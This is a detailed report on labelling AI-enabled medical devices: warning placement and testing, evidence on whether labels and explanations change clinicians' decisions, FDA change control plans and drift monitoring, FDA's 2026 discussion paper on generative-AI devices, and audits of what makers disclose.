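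Some limits should not depend on a warning. FDA cautions in the draft that disclosing a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a group of intended users, may not be enough to control it. If the sepsis score is meaningless after a first episode, the hospital can program the software to stop displaying it. The maker of the Disease X software could have it check the record for a pacemaker and return an error message if it finds one, as it already does for a poor-quality trace. Warnings are for limits that software cannot enforce, such as uncertain results for a group with few test patients.

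### Where to put a warning

A separate document suits a committee but is little help to a clinician, who would have to remember it weeks later. A link beside the score is easier to reach, but readers will follow it only if they already suspect a problem. Text on the results screen reaches everyone who sees the result, but it competes for attention with everything else there. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of drug interaction alerts. A permanent banner about untested populations would probably work no better.

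A system should show a warning only when it applies. The MHRA's published joint principles support this. If the maker tested the system only on adults over 22, the warning should appear for a 19-year-old patient but not for patients in the tested age range.

The Disease X software puts its warning in the right place but words it poorly. When the result is negative, the screen shows the message "please use clinical judgment and determine if further evaluation is necessary". The more useful advice about high-risk patients is in the indications for use, which few clinicians will have open.

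FDA favours labels that expand on demand for digital model cards. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety*, want labels to link to deeper layers of open, detailed information, and want makers to refine them through user testing. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bracamonte and colleagues found that non-experts considered longer versions of a model card less understandable than shorter ones. But readers may never open a collapsed section, so the warnings and the advice on negative results belong in the part that is always visible. The training data and the subgroup tables can go in the sections that expand.

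### Testing whether readers can find and apply it

FDA's draft recommends, in an appendix on usability, that a maker relying on a warning to control a risk have evidence that the warning works. If a device involves a "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all, the maker should test it formally under FDA's separate guidance on human factors. Formal testing is optional for other devices, but if the maker counts information as a risk control, FDA wants it to show that users can find and apply that information, with test and analysis plans written beforehand. For more complex products, FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next.

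The FDA expects more misreading when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, and when updates change the model. A sepsis alert can meet all four conditions.

Only questions with right and wrong answers can identify readers who are confident but mistaken. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that researchers have used, and many of them just ask participants whether they agree with statements such as "The model outcomes are clear and understandable". Others check participants' answers. One study asked which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, and another measured the gap between how much each factor influenced the model and how much participants believed it did.

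A tester can check a label with a short set of cases. For example, the tester could give clinicians the Sepsis Watch label and a description of an intensive care patient with a high score, then ask what they would do. A small test can catch a badly worded warning, but it finds only common errors, so it cannot prove that a warning is good. If 15 clinicians all answer correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in five.

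Testing can also improve how a label presents its numbers. *Impact Assessment Card* describes an experiment that redesigned the table of correct and incorrect results for non-experts. Putting the technical terms in context and using flow charts to show the reading direction significantly improved comprehension. On a medical label, "patients with Disease X whom the software missed" is therefore a safer heading than "false negatives", at least for patients and administrators.

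### Whether more information changes decisions

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of label content on physicians. They drew a random sample of 10,000 US family and internal medicine physicians and closed the online survey in January 2024, once 420 had taken part. Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which might call for a referral, or depression, which might call for a prescription. A fictional AI tool, MedAssist, then recommended for or against treatment.

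The researchers varied how much the physicians learned about the tool. Some read five sentences on how the hospital used it, how to operate it and which records it used. Others read those and five more on where its developers had built and trained it, its training data and its AUROC. The extra sentences cover much of what a model card contains.

The extra information did not significantly change physicians' confidence, their view of whether the tool had improved care, their trust in the tool, or their decision to treat or refer. The result closest to significance was a 0.14-point rise, on a five-point scale, in agreement with "I am confident in this decision", but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.072). Experience mattered more, with physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, rating the tool's contribution to care 0.35 points higher.

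Only about 4% of the sampled physicians took part in the study, the cases were hypothetical, and nobody measured whether the decisions were right. The extra sentences also contained no warning. An AUROC and a training site give a physician no particular reason to treat this woman differently, so the study is a fair test of background information but provides little evidence about how physicians would respond to a warning like "do not use in patients under 25".

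Patients respond to more information about a tool, but not always to the most useful information. The same team had earlier found that a slightly fuller description of a tool made patients more comfortable with it. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports two survey experiments that tested prototype labels for a heart device. Most participants found the labels easy to read. Clinician oversight, regulatory approval, high performance and the device's added value raised trust and willingness to use the device the most. Participants cared less about whether the maker had validated the device internally or externally, although a purchasing committee should treat this as one of the first things to check.

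FDA's draft cites research that appropriate transparency information more than doubles willingness to use a device. This is weak support for labels, because greater willingness is good only if the device is worth using. Clinicians express similar views to patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, found that 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The sample was small (the 95% interval for the first figure is 67% to 88%), and the study recorded opinions about information rather than how people used it.

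### Whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model

Unlike a label, an explanation concerns one result. It might be a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that drove the diagnosis. Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

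Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time. A sound model with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. The biased model's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

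Later reviews mostly agree. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, lists the harm from wrong advice among its most robust findings. Clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally they made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

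These experiments don't show whether a plain statement of the model's error rate would work better. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group saw the algorithm's performance figures, but the researchers had set them at levels good enough for clinical use, and the advice was correct in every case. The study therefore can't show whether a poor figure makes clinicians more careful. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to infer the bias from a picture. A sentence such as "this model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80" requires less interpretation, so it might work better, but someone should test it before a maker relies on it.

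Leaving out a tool's limits may also lead physicians to trust it too much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when these contradicted an AI tool's suggestions. The researchers had not told them whether the tool had been validated, and suspect the physicians assumed that it had been and that it made no errors. They did not measure this, but if they are right, a hospital running an untested tool should display "not yet tested on our patients" on screen.

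A trial of warnings would not need to be large. Suppose 60% of clinicians rely on a score when the label advises against it, and a better warning would cut this to 45%. If each clinician judged one such case, a trial would need about 170 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can reduce the number by giving each person several cases. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 professionals, mostly nurses, 21 cases each and recorded whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, which is a better outcome to measure than trust.

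### Do labels fail because clinicians do not read them?

ONC used this argument to repeal its label for tools in health records. The argument is probably right that few clinicians opened a label at the bedside. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that clinicians lack time, training and relevant information from manufacturers, but it calls for mandatory standard documentation, like the leaflet in a medicine packet. ONC had not expected clinicians to find the labels unaided. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to ask their leadership and their software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

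Kim and colleagues showed physicians the information directly, in ten sentences, and found no measurable effect. This suggests that reading may not be the main obstacle. More likely, a model's training site and AUROC are rarely relevant to one patient's treatment, so moving the same text onto the alert screen would do little good. Clinicians need the two or three warnings that would change what they do, and the rest should go to people who make other decisions.

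Health systems buying AI do look for this information. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate AI before buying it. Their leaders reported that each evaluation took between two weeks and two months. Collecting the information needed to begin took the longest, and much of the time went to missing documents and repeated questions to vendors. The systems asked very similar questions about validation, limits and monitoring. CHAI has an interest in this finding because it promotes its own model card, and it did not measure how much time a completed card saves.

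The case for using labels in monitoring is weaker. A hospital needs the maker's original performance figures to notice that a tool has got worse, and a label is a convenient place to keep them. Participants in CHAI's exercise found that model cards covered much of the descriptive information, but they still had questions about continuous monitoring and what happens after an incident.

ONC's better argument, compared with the one about busy clinicians, was that it had no public evidence that the labels had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on local data. It said this in the proposed repeal, quoted by Healthcare Dive. Committees make those decisions, so their decisions are the right place to look for a benefit from the labels. Hospitals could supply the evidence with little effort by recording, for each product they review, whether something on the label led them to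 reject it, restrict it to certain patients or change its threshold.

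## Keeping the label current, and labelling products built on language models

A label gives performance figures for one version of a product in one group of patients. Those figures can go out of date when the maker updates the software, a hospital changes the equipment that supplies its data, or the patient population changes. The FDA has final guidance on planned software updates but only a discussion paper on products built on language models, where the part that changes may belong to another company.

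### Why a label goes out of date

A maker may retrain its model on more patients, move the threshold or add support for another scanner, and each change can alter sensitivity and specificity. The maker knows about these updates, but it may not know when the software's input changes and the software does not, for example because a hospital has replaced its electrocardiogram machines or a scanner company has changed how its scanners sharpen images.

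Patient populations change too. A clinic that used the Disease X software on people with symptoms might start screening everyone over 50. The disease would be less common in that group, so the positive predictive value would fall even if the software stayed the same. Changes in medical practice can have a similar effect. If doctors start ordering a blood test earlier, a model that uses the order as an input will receive different data.

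FDA lists similar causes in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), monitoring would include checking for drift, a loss of performance that follows changes in the patients, the data environment or the underlying model.

### Updates that FDA agrees to in advance

A maker must generally send FDA a new submission before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that wants to retrain its model every six months could therefore need a review each time. To avoid this, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan describing future changes, which FDA reviews together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, several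 years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It is final but nonbinding, and it follows a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

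- a description of each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it
- a protocol covering the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and update procedure
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

In the 2024 text, FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining the model on new patients to improve its accuracy and making it compatible with another brand of scanner. A maker could also add a specific claim for a subgroup within the original patient population, after retraining on more patients from that subgroup. Every change has to keep the device within its intended use, and FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan for the Disease X software could cover a new electrocardiogram machine, but extending the software from adults to children would probably need a new submission.

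FDA also asks whether the software will apply each change automatically, how often changes will occur, and whether every hospital will get the same changes. If each hospital's copy adapts to its own patients, no single set of figures on a label describes every copy. The maker can state the limits within which the software may change, but each hospital will have to add its own results.

### What users should learn after each change

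FDA recommends that the labelling state from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, because updates may change its performance, its inputs or the way people use it. After a change that affects use, the maker should add:

- what changed, with the current performance, the data behind the change, the inputs and outputs, and the supporting evidence
- how the maker carried out the change
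- how users will learn about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history

These are recommendations, but they carry legal weight once a maker writes them into its plan. The plan's protocol includes the update procedure and what the maker will tell users. If a maker does not follow its plan, FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. A maker that promised new figures with every release therefore takes a legal risk if it sends hospitals only the software. Congress also allows FDA to require any labelling that users need for safe use as the device changes. Yoo notes in a summary of the 2025 version that a plan may have to include the proposed label edits as well as the changes themselves.

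FDA wants the public summary of a device to describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about updates. A hospital can read this before buying to learn what may change. The summary's performance figures are less useful later, because they describe the device as FDA authorised it and the hospital may be running a version several updates newer. Rival makers' summaries can also describe an outdated version of the original device, since the law requires makers to compare their products with the version that preceded any changes under the plan.

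### An update that shifts sensitivity

Suppose the maker of the Disease X software retrains its model under a plan, and version 2 detects more cases but raises more false alarms. The version 1 figures below come from FDA's example, and the version 2 figures are invented.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 88% |
| Specificity | 83% | 80% |
| Per 1,000 patients, 200 with the disease: detected / missed / wrongly flagged | 168 / 32 / 136 | 176 / 24 / 160 |
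| Positive predictive value in that group | 55% | 52% |
| Per 1,000 patients, 50 with the disease: detected / missed / wrongly flagged | 42 / 8 / 162 | 44 / 6 / 190 |
| Positive predictive value in that group | 21% | 19% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result, if it was 50% before | 16% | 13% |

Version 2 would meet both of the maker's targets on a test of 25,000 patients like the one in FDA's example. The lower confidence limit would be about 87% for sensitivity, against a target of 75%, and about 51% for positive predictive value, against a target of 50%. The maker could release version 2 without asking FDA again if the plan covered the change.

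With the update, a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease would order about 30 more echocardiograms per 1,000 patients to detect two more cases. Some clinics would accept that and others would not have the staff, so clinics need these figures before they install the update. The warning about negative results also changes, from "about one in six" to "about one in eight".

The overall figures could also hide a loss. Of the 5,000 test patients with the disease, suppose 500 had their traces recorded on machine C. Version 1 detected 420 of them, or 84%, and version 2 detects only 375, or 75%. Among the other 4,500, the number detected rises from 3,780 to 4,025. Overall sensitivity is still 88%. If the plan sets a pass mark only for the overall result, a hospital that uses machine C will receive a worse product as an upgrade. The maker should set pass marks for important groups and machines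 in the plan, and report them for both versions. An entry in the version history could read:

> Version 2.0 (1 March 2027) replaces version 1.3. We retrained the model on more patients. In a clinic where 50 patients in 1,000 have Disease X, it should detect about 44 of them (previously 42) and wrongly flag about 190 people (previously 162). On machine C, it detected 375 of 500 cases, down from 420, so we recommend that clinics using machine C stay on version 1.3. We have used the same test set of 25,000 patients twice, once for each version.

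The last sentence is there because a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developers keep retraining until a version passes on the same patients, those patients have in effect become tuning data. Testing each major version on new patients avoids this but makes versions harder to compare.

### Version numbers, retesting and monitoring results

A label needs the software version, the threshold in use, the dates when the test patients received care, and its own date. If the device has a change control plan, the label can also give the plan's title and version number, which FDA includes in its authorisation letter. Makers should keep old labels available because hospitals do not all update at once, as with Epic's two sepsis models.

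The label should also state what calls for a new test.

| Event | Who is likely to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Maker | Repeat the final test, overall and by group, and tell hospitals before release |
| New scanner, or new software on an old one | Hospital | Test on patients from that machine before relying on the results |
| New clinic or screening programme | Hospital | Recalculate the predictive values and check them locally |
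| Share of patients flagged leaves its usual range | Hospital | Check the version, then the equipment, then the patients |

A hospital can track the share of patients that the software flags without knowing anyone's diagnosis. At a prevalence of 5%, version 1 of the Disease X software would flag about 20% of patients. In a month with 1,000 patients, chance alone would usually keep the figure between 18% and 23%. Version 2 would flag 23.4% on average, so the monthly figure would exceed this range in about two months out of three, even if nobody had told the hospital about the update. The check gives a false warning about one month in 20 and cannot identify the cause of a change. It can also miss a fault that makes the software flag the wrong patients but the same number of them.

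For radiology software, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* describes combining automatic alerts for drift with periodic review by radiologists. A monitoring entry on the label should give the period, the software version, the number of patients, who checked the results and what they found, because a reader can't tell from "monitored continuously" whether the product still works.

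### Products built on language models

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text in reply to a request. Companies use these models to draft summaries of patients' records, answer patients' questions or suggest diagnoses. Most take a foundation model built by another company and add instructions (the "prompt"), sources for it to consult, and filters that block unsuitable answers.

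This makes several entries on an ordinary label unreliable or impossible to fill in. The maker may not know which patients' records, if any, were in the training data. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that makers may also lack information on the model's design, testing, limits and updates. The same question can produce different answers on different days. Users can type anything, so a tool built to explain test results may advise someone on a drug dose. Because the product does many things, a single sensitivity figure cannot describe its performance.

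Few of these products have reached the market as regulated devices. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that none on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, cites a partial exception, a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model conducts the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol and a supervising clinician. Many other tools, such as those that draft clinical notes, may fall outside device law, and their buyers depend on whatever label the vendor chooses to provide.

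### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and FDA leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sorts the paper's 26 questions into five categories: risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models, and AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. None of the categories is about labels, but much of the paper affects what a label could contain.

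FDA would rate risk on two scales: how independently the product acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score sits low on the first scale, and software that prescribes without supervision sits at the top. FDA would judge the substance of an output, not its wording, so adding "talk to your doctor" might not make firm advice less directive. Likewise, a label that says "for information only" will not accurately describe a chatbot that tells patients to change their insulin dose.

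FDA is considering an evaluation approach that resembles the way clinicians qualify. A maker would first run the product through standard test cases, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. This second step could use past patient records, a "shadow" trial in which the product runs in a clinic but nobody acts on its output, or, for some products, a full clinical study. FDA says the usual method may not work because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

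FDA would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the foundation model alone, and the label should report performance on the same basis. The model supplier's score on medical exam questions describes the model before the product's maker added a prompt, sources and filters, so the label should not present that score as the product's performance.

FDA's main idea on transparency is a confidential file that the developer of a foundation model could voluntarily submit, covering the origin of the model's training data, known failures, results by patient group and commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. This would help FDA's reviewers but do little for readers of labels, since the information would stay confidential and even the device maker might not see it. According to Innolitics, FDA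 acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### What the label can state instead

Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA would consider testing, most of which could become label entries. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, expressing uncertainty, following current guidelines, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, and working equally well across patient groups.

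| Usual entry | Entry for a product built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Training data | Name, supplier and version of the underlying model; any data the maker added; "the supplier has not disclosed its training data" where that is true |
| Intended use | The tasks tested, the requests the product should refuse, and how often it refuses them |
| Sensitivity and specificity | A separate result for each task |
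| No usual equivalent | Error and fabrication rates, with the number of cases and of repeated runs |
| Subgroup performance | Results by age, sex and race, and also by language, dialect, accent and reading level |
| Software version | Versions of the prompt, sources and filters as well as the model |

Sensitivity and specificity still work for tasks that have a right answer. Suppose a maker tests a patient chatbot on 1,000 conversations, 50 of them with someone who needs emergency care. If the chatbot sends 45 of those 50 to hospital, and 190 of the other 950, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. FDA considers unnecessary referrals potentially harmful, as well as missed emergencies, because unnecessary visits cost money and cause anxiety, and patients may stop trusting the advice. The test should include long conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general information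 and gradually move to giving instructions.

Products that generate free text need a different performance measure. FDA names fabricated content that looks authentic as a risk, although none of its ten headings mentions it. To measure fabrication, a maker could have a product summarise 500 radiology reports five times each and ask clinicians to check all 2,500 summaries. If 50 summaries contain an invented finding, the fabrication rate is 2%. Those 50 could come from 10 reports where all five summaries contain an invented finding or from 50 reports where only one does, so the share of reports affected could be 2% or 10%. A label should therefore give both the share of summaries that contain a fabrication and the share of reports with at least one such summary.

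Repeated runs also make a test look larger than it is. If 500 reports are each summarised five times and the same 10 fail every time, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 1.1% to 3.6%. Treating all 2,500 summaries as independent would wrongly narrow it to between 1.5% and 2.6%. With no fabrications in 500 reports, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 12 a day in a hospital that produces 2,000 summaries daily. The label should also separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, and count omissions, because a summary that leaves out a tumour may contain nothing false.

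Checking so much text is expensive, so Innolitics favours having another language model judge most of it after clinicians have marked a sample. FDA would expect the judge to be independent of the device maker and the model developer, as it would expect of a human expert. If a maker uses a language model as a judge, the label should disclose this and report how often the model agreed with clinicians.

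The supplier may also change the underlying model, possibly without telling the device maker. Hall Render notes that such changes are hard to specify in advance, so they fit poorly in a change control plan. Lenz adds that performance may drift without any identifiable change, while the quality rules require new checks only after a design change. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a set of test cases every night. A label can state whether the version is fixed, when the maker last ran the tests, and what happens if the results get worse.

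### The comments on the discussion paper

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers, rather than doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for fabrication rates and model updates, which a doctor cannot assess from one summary. It is weaker for local performance, since only the hospital sees its own patients and workflow. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for oversight in proportion to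 risk that protects patients and supports innovation, an aim that FDA and most companies would share.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby whose members include device makers, foundation model providers and health systems, is more specific in its letter. It objects to broad claims of "competency" and wants makers to test each clinical task and identify where the system is reliable, where it is not, what remains uncertain and which safeguards it needs. The Chamber proposes this as a method of evaluation, but the list is close to what a label would contain. It also asks for clear criteria and worked examples for the two risk scales, and opposes using the scales as an unofficial new classification of devices.

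FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber argues instead that risk depends on what happens between the output and any medical decision. A tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a drug today. Both points can be true, and a label can help by stating whether a clinician sees the output before the patient acts on it.

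FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money, supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz observes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade before, and criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should set the requirements that determine pass marks. If FDA accepts the trade, the first label for such a product will contain less evidence than usual, so the maker should list what it has not yet established and give a date for the first monitoring results.

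Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Until formal policy arrives, individual clearances set the precedents, as they did for change control plans.

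## Checking what makers disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for nearly every AI device it authorises, so anyone can count how many makers report the race of their test patients or the size of their test. Several teams have done so. Most summaries omit most of the information that belongs on a label, although reporting on patient groups has improved since about 2021.

### How an audit works

Auditors start by downloading a complete set of device summaries. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 331 of them that year. Auditors then write a codebook, a fixed list of questions with a rule for what counts as an answer. For example, if one question is whether the summary reports race, the codebook needs a rule for summaries that list race as unknown for most patients. Two people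 code each summary separately, compare their answers, and settle any differences by discussion or by asking a third person.

Few teams do all of this, because double coding is slow. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had two regulatory experts code the same 11 summaries. The experts agreed on 91% of answers about test sites and prospective testing, and on 86% of answers about other items. Agreement on rare items can be high by chance. Two coders who each ticked 10% of the boxes at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

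Li and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, do the coding, and it matched the human answers at least about 80% of the time on most items. A keyword search matched them only 50% of the time on whether a summary mentioned clinical testing. With statistical correction, a 20% error rate may be tolerable for following trends across 1,200 files, but it is too high for judging one product.

### What the audits of FDA summaries found

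Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the files of 692 devices that FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. They based their questions on CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI. One expert read each file, and the team discussed only the unclear entries. Race or ethnicity appeared in 25 files (3.6%) and socioeconomic information in 6. The preprint gives the share of files with no age as 81.6%, but its count of 134 files that did give an age makes it 80.6%. The number of patients was missing from 435 files (63%). The race figure is best taken from the preprint's results, because its discussion section gives 14.5%.

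Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, audited 691 devices, almost the same set as Muralidharan and colleagues. Six people extracted the data using a shared codebook. They found demographic characteristics in 31 files (4.5%), whereas Muralidharan and colleagues found demographics of some kind in 153 (22.1%). The two audits probably defined demographics differently. Lin and colleagues sorted their 31 files by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so they seem to have counted only files that reported race. The two audits nearly agree on how many files did so.

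Lin and colleagues found separate results for at least one kind of patient group in only 60 files, with results by sex in 49, by age in 37 and by race in 17. The median reported sample size was 300 patients, which is too few for reliable results in small groups.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 summaries, all for devices from 2024. Of these, 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity, 73 (43.5%) gave sex, and 49 (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity. The sample probably misses some 2024 devices, because the team used FDA's list in May 2025 and FDA added clearances dating back to 28 September 2024 only in July 2025, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

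*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites a count by the news site STAT of 161 products that the FDA authorised between 2012 and 2020.

| Audit | Files | Race or ethnicity given | Sample size given |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAT's tally | 161, from 2012 to 2020 | 7 (4.3%) | 73 (45%) |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, from 1995 to 2023 | 25 (3.6%) | 257 (37%) |
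| Lin and colleagues | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | 31 (4.5%), if "demographic" means race | 323 (47%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | 26 (15.5%) | Not counted |

The newest audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It used keywords to search 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI. Seven researchers judged whether each match was real evidence or a passing mention, and met weekly to settle doubtful cases. Fairness required evidence such as results by subgroup, and universality required testing on more than one hospital, device or dataset. The researchers report evidence of fairness in 25.0% of summaries, universality in 33.5% and explainability in 3.5%, and no summary had evidence for all six principles.

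Those percentages overstate how much makers disclose, because Salih and colleagues dropped 586 files in which they found no relevant evidence and calculated the rates from the remaining 519. Across all 1,105 files, the rate falls to 11.8% for fairness and 15.7% for universality, and about 65% of summaries have no evidence for any of the six principles.

A summary can also omit a study that exists elsewhere. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered clinical trials of every device listed as of 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices. Nine of the trials reported a subgroup analysis, and three of those covered race or ethnicity. The team relied on links from FDA's pages, so it would have missed any trials not linked there.

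### Whether disclosure has improved

Reporting on patient groups has improved. Lin and colleagues found some subgroup assessment in 2.5% of files from before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. In the audit by Salih and colleagues, the share of included files with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Race reporting was about four times as common in the 2024 files as in the older ones. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%.

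Other items got worse or stayed flat. Reporting of usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2% between 2021 and 2025. Lin and colleagues found safety assessment results in 36.8% of files from before 2021 and 13.4% of later ones. Salih and colleagues found that newer summaries were not more likely to cover at least three of the six principles (odds ratio 1.02 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19).

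FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 cannot have caused most of the improvement, which had already begun. The 2025 files are also a poor test of the draft, because makers must have submitted many of the devices cleared that year before FDA published it. The median review in 2024 took 162 days, so a maker that submitted a device on the day of publication would typically have received clearance in mid-June. None of these audits covers disclosure on patient groups in 2026, the first full year in which the draft could have shaped most submissions.

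### Devices sold in Europe

Auditors have less information to work with in Europe. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implantable and class III devices, which leaves out most AI software. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* describes Eudamed, the European device register, as still incomplete and lacking detail on what products do and how their makers validated them.

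*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public information on 14 radiology products in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class. It drew on company websites, open-access papers with a company co-author, an independent product catalogue and Eudamed. One researcher scored each product on 55 questions, giving 1 point for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Seven products had no public information on their training data. Five had some public results by demographic group.

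Published papers accounted for most of the difference in scores. The ten products with a paper scored at least 22.7%, while the four without one scored at most 11.8%. A buyer in Europe should therefore search the medical literature before concluding that a maker has disclosed nothing. An earlier survey, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed evidence for only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market, so the search will often find nothing.

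Fehr and colleagues searched each company's website for at most ten minutes, so their scores may be too low, though the limit is realistic because few buyers would search for longer. They collected the material in January 2023, so the scores are also old.

### Published model cards

The closest thing to an audit of medical model cards is *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022). It combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items and checked the documentation of 12 models already in use, all from one vendor. The median model's documentation included 39% of the items. Commonly requested items were usually included, but there was often little information on fairness or on reliability, including external validation. Nobody has published a comparable count for the HTI-1 source attributes.

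No label could hold all 220 items, and some of the guidelines were for research papers, so a median of 39% is not as bad as it sounds. The missing items on reliability and fairness matter more, because a purchasing committee needs them.

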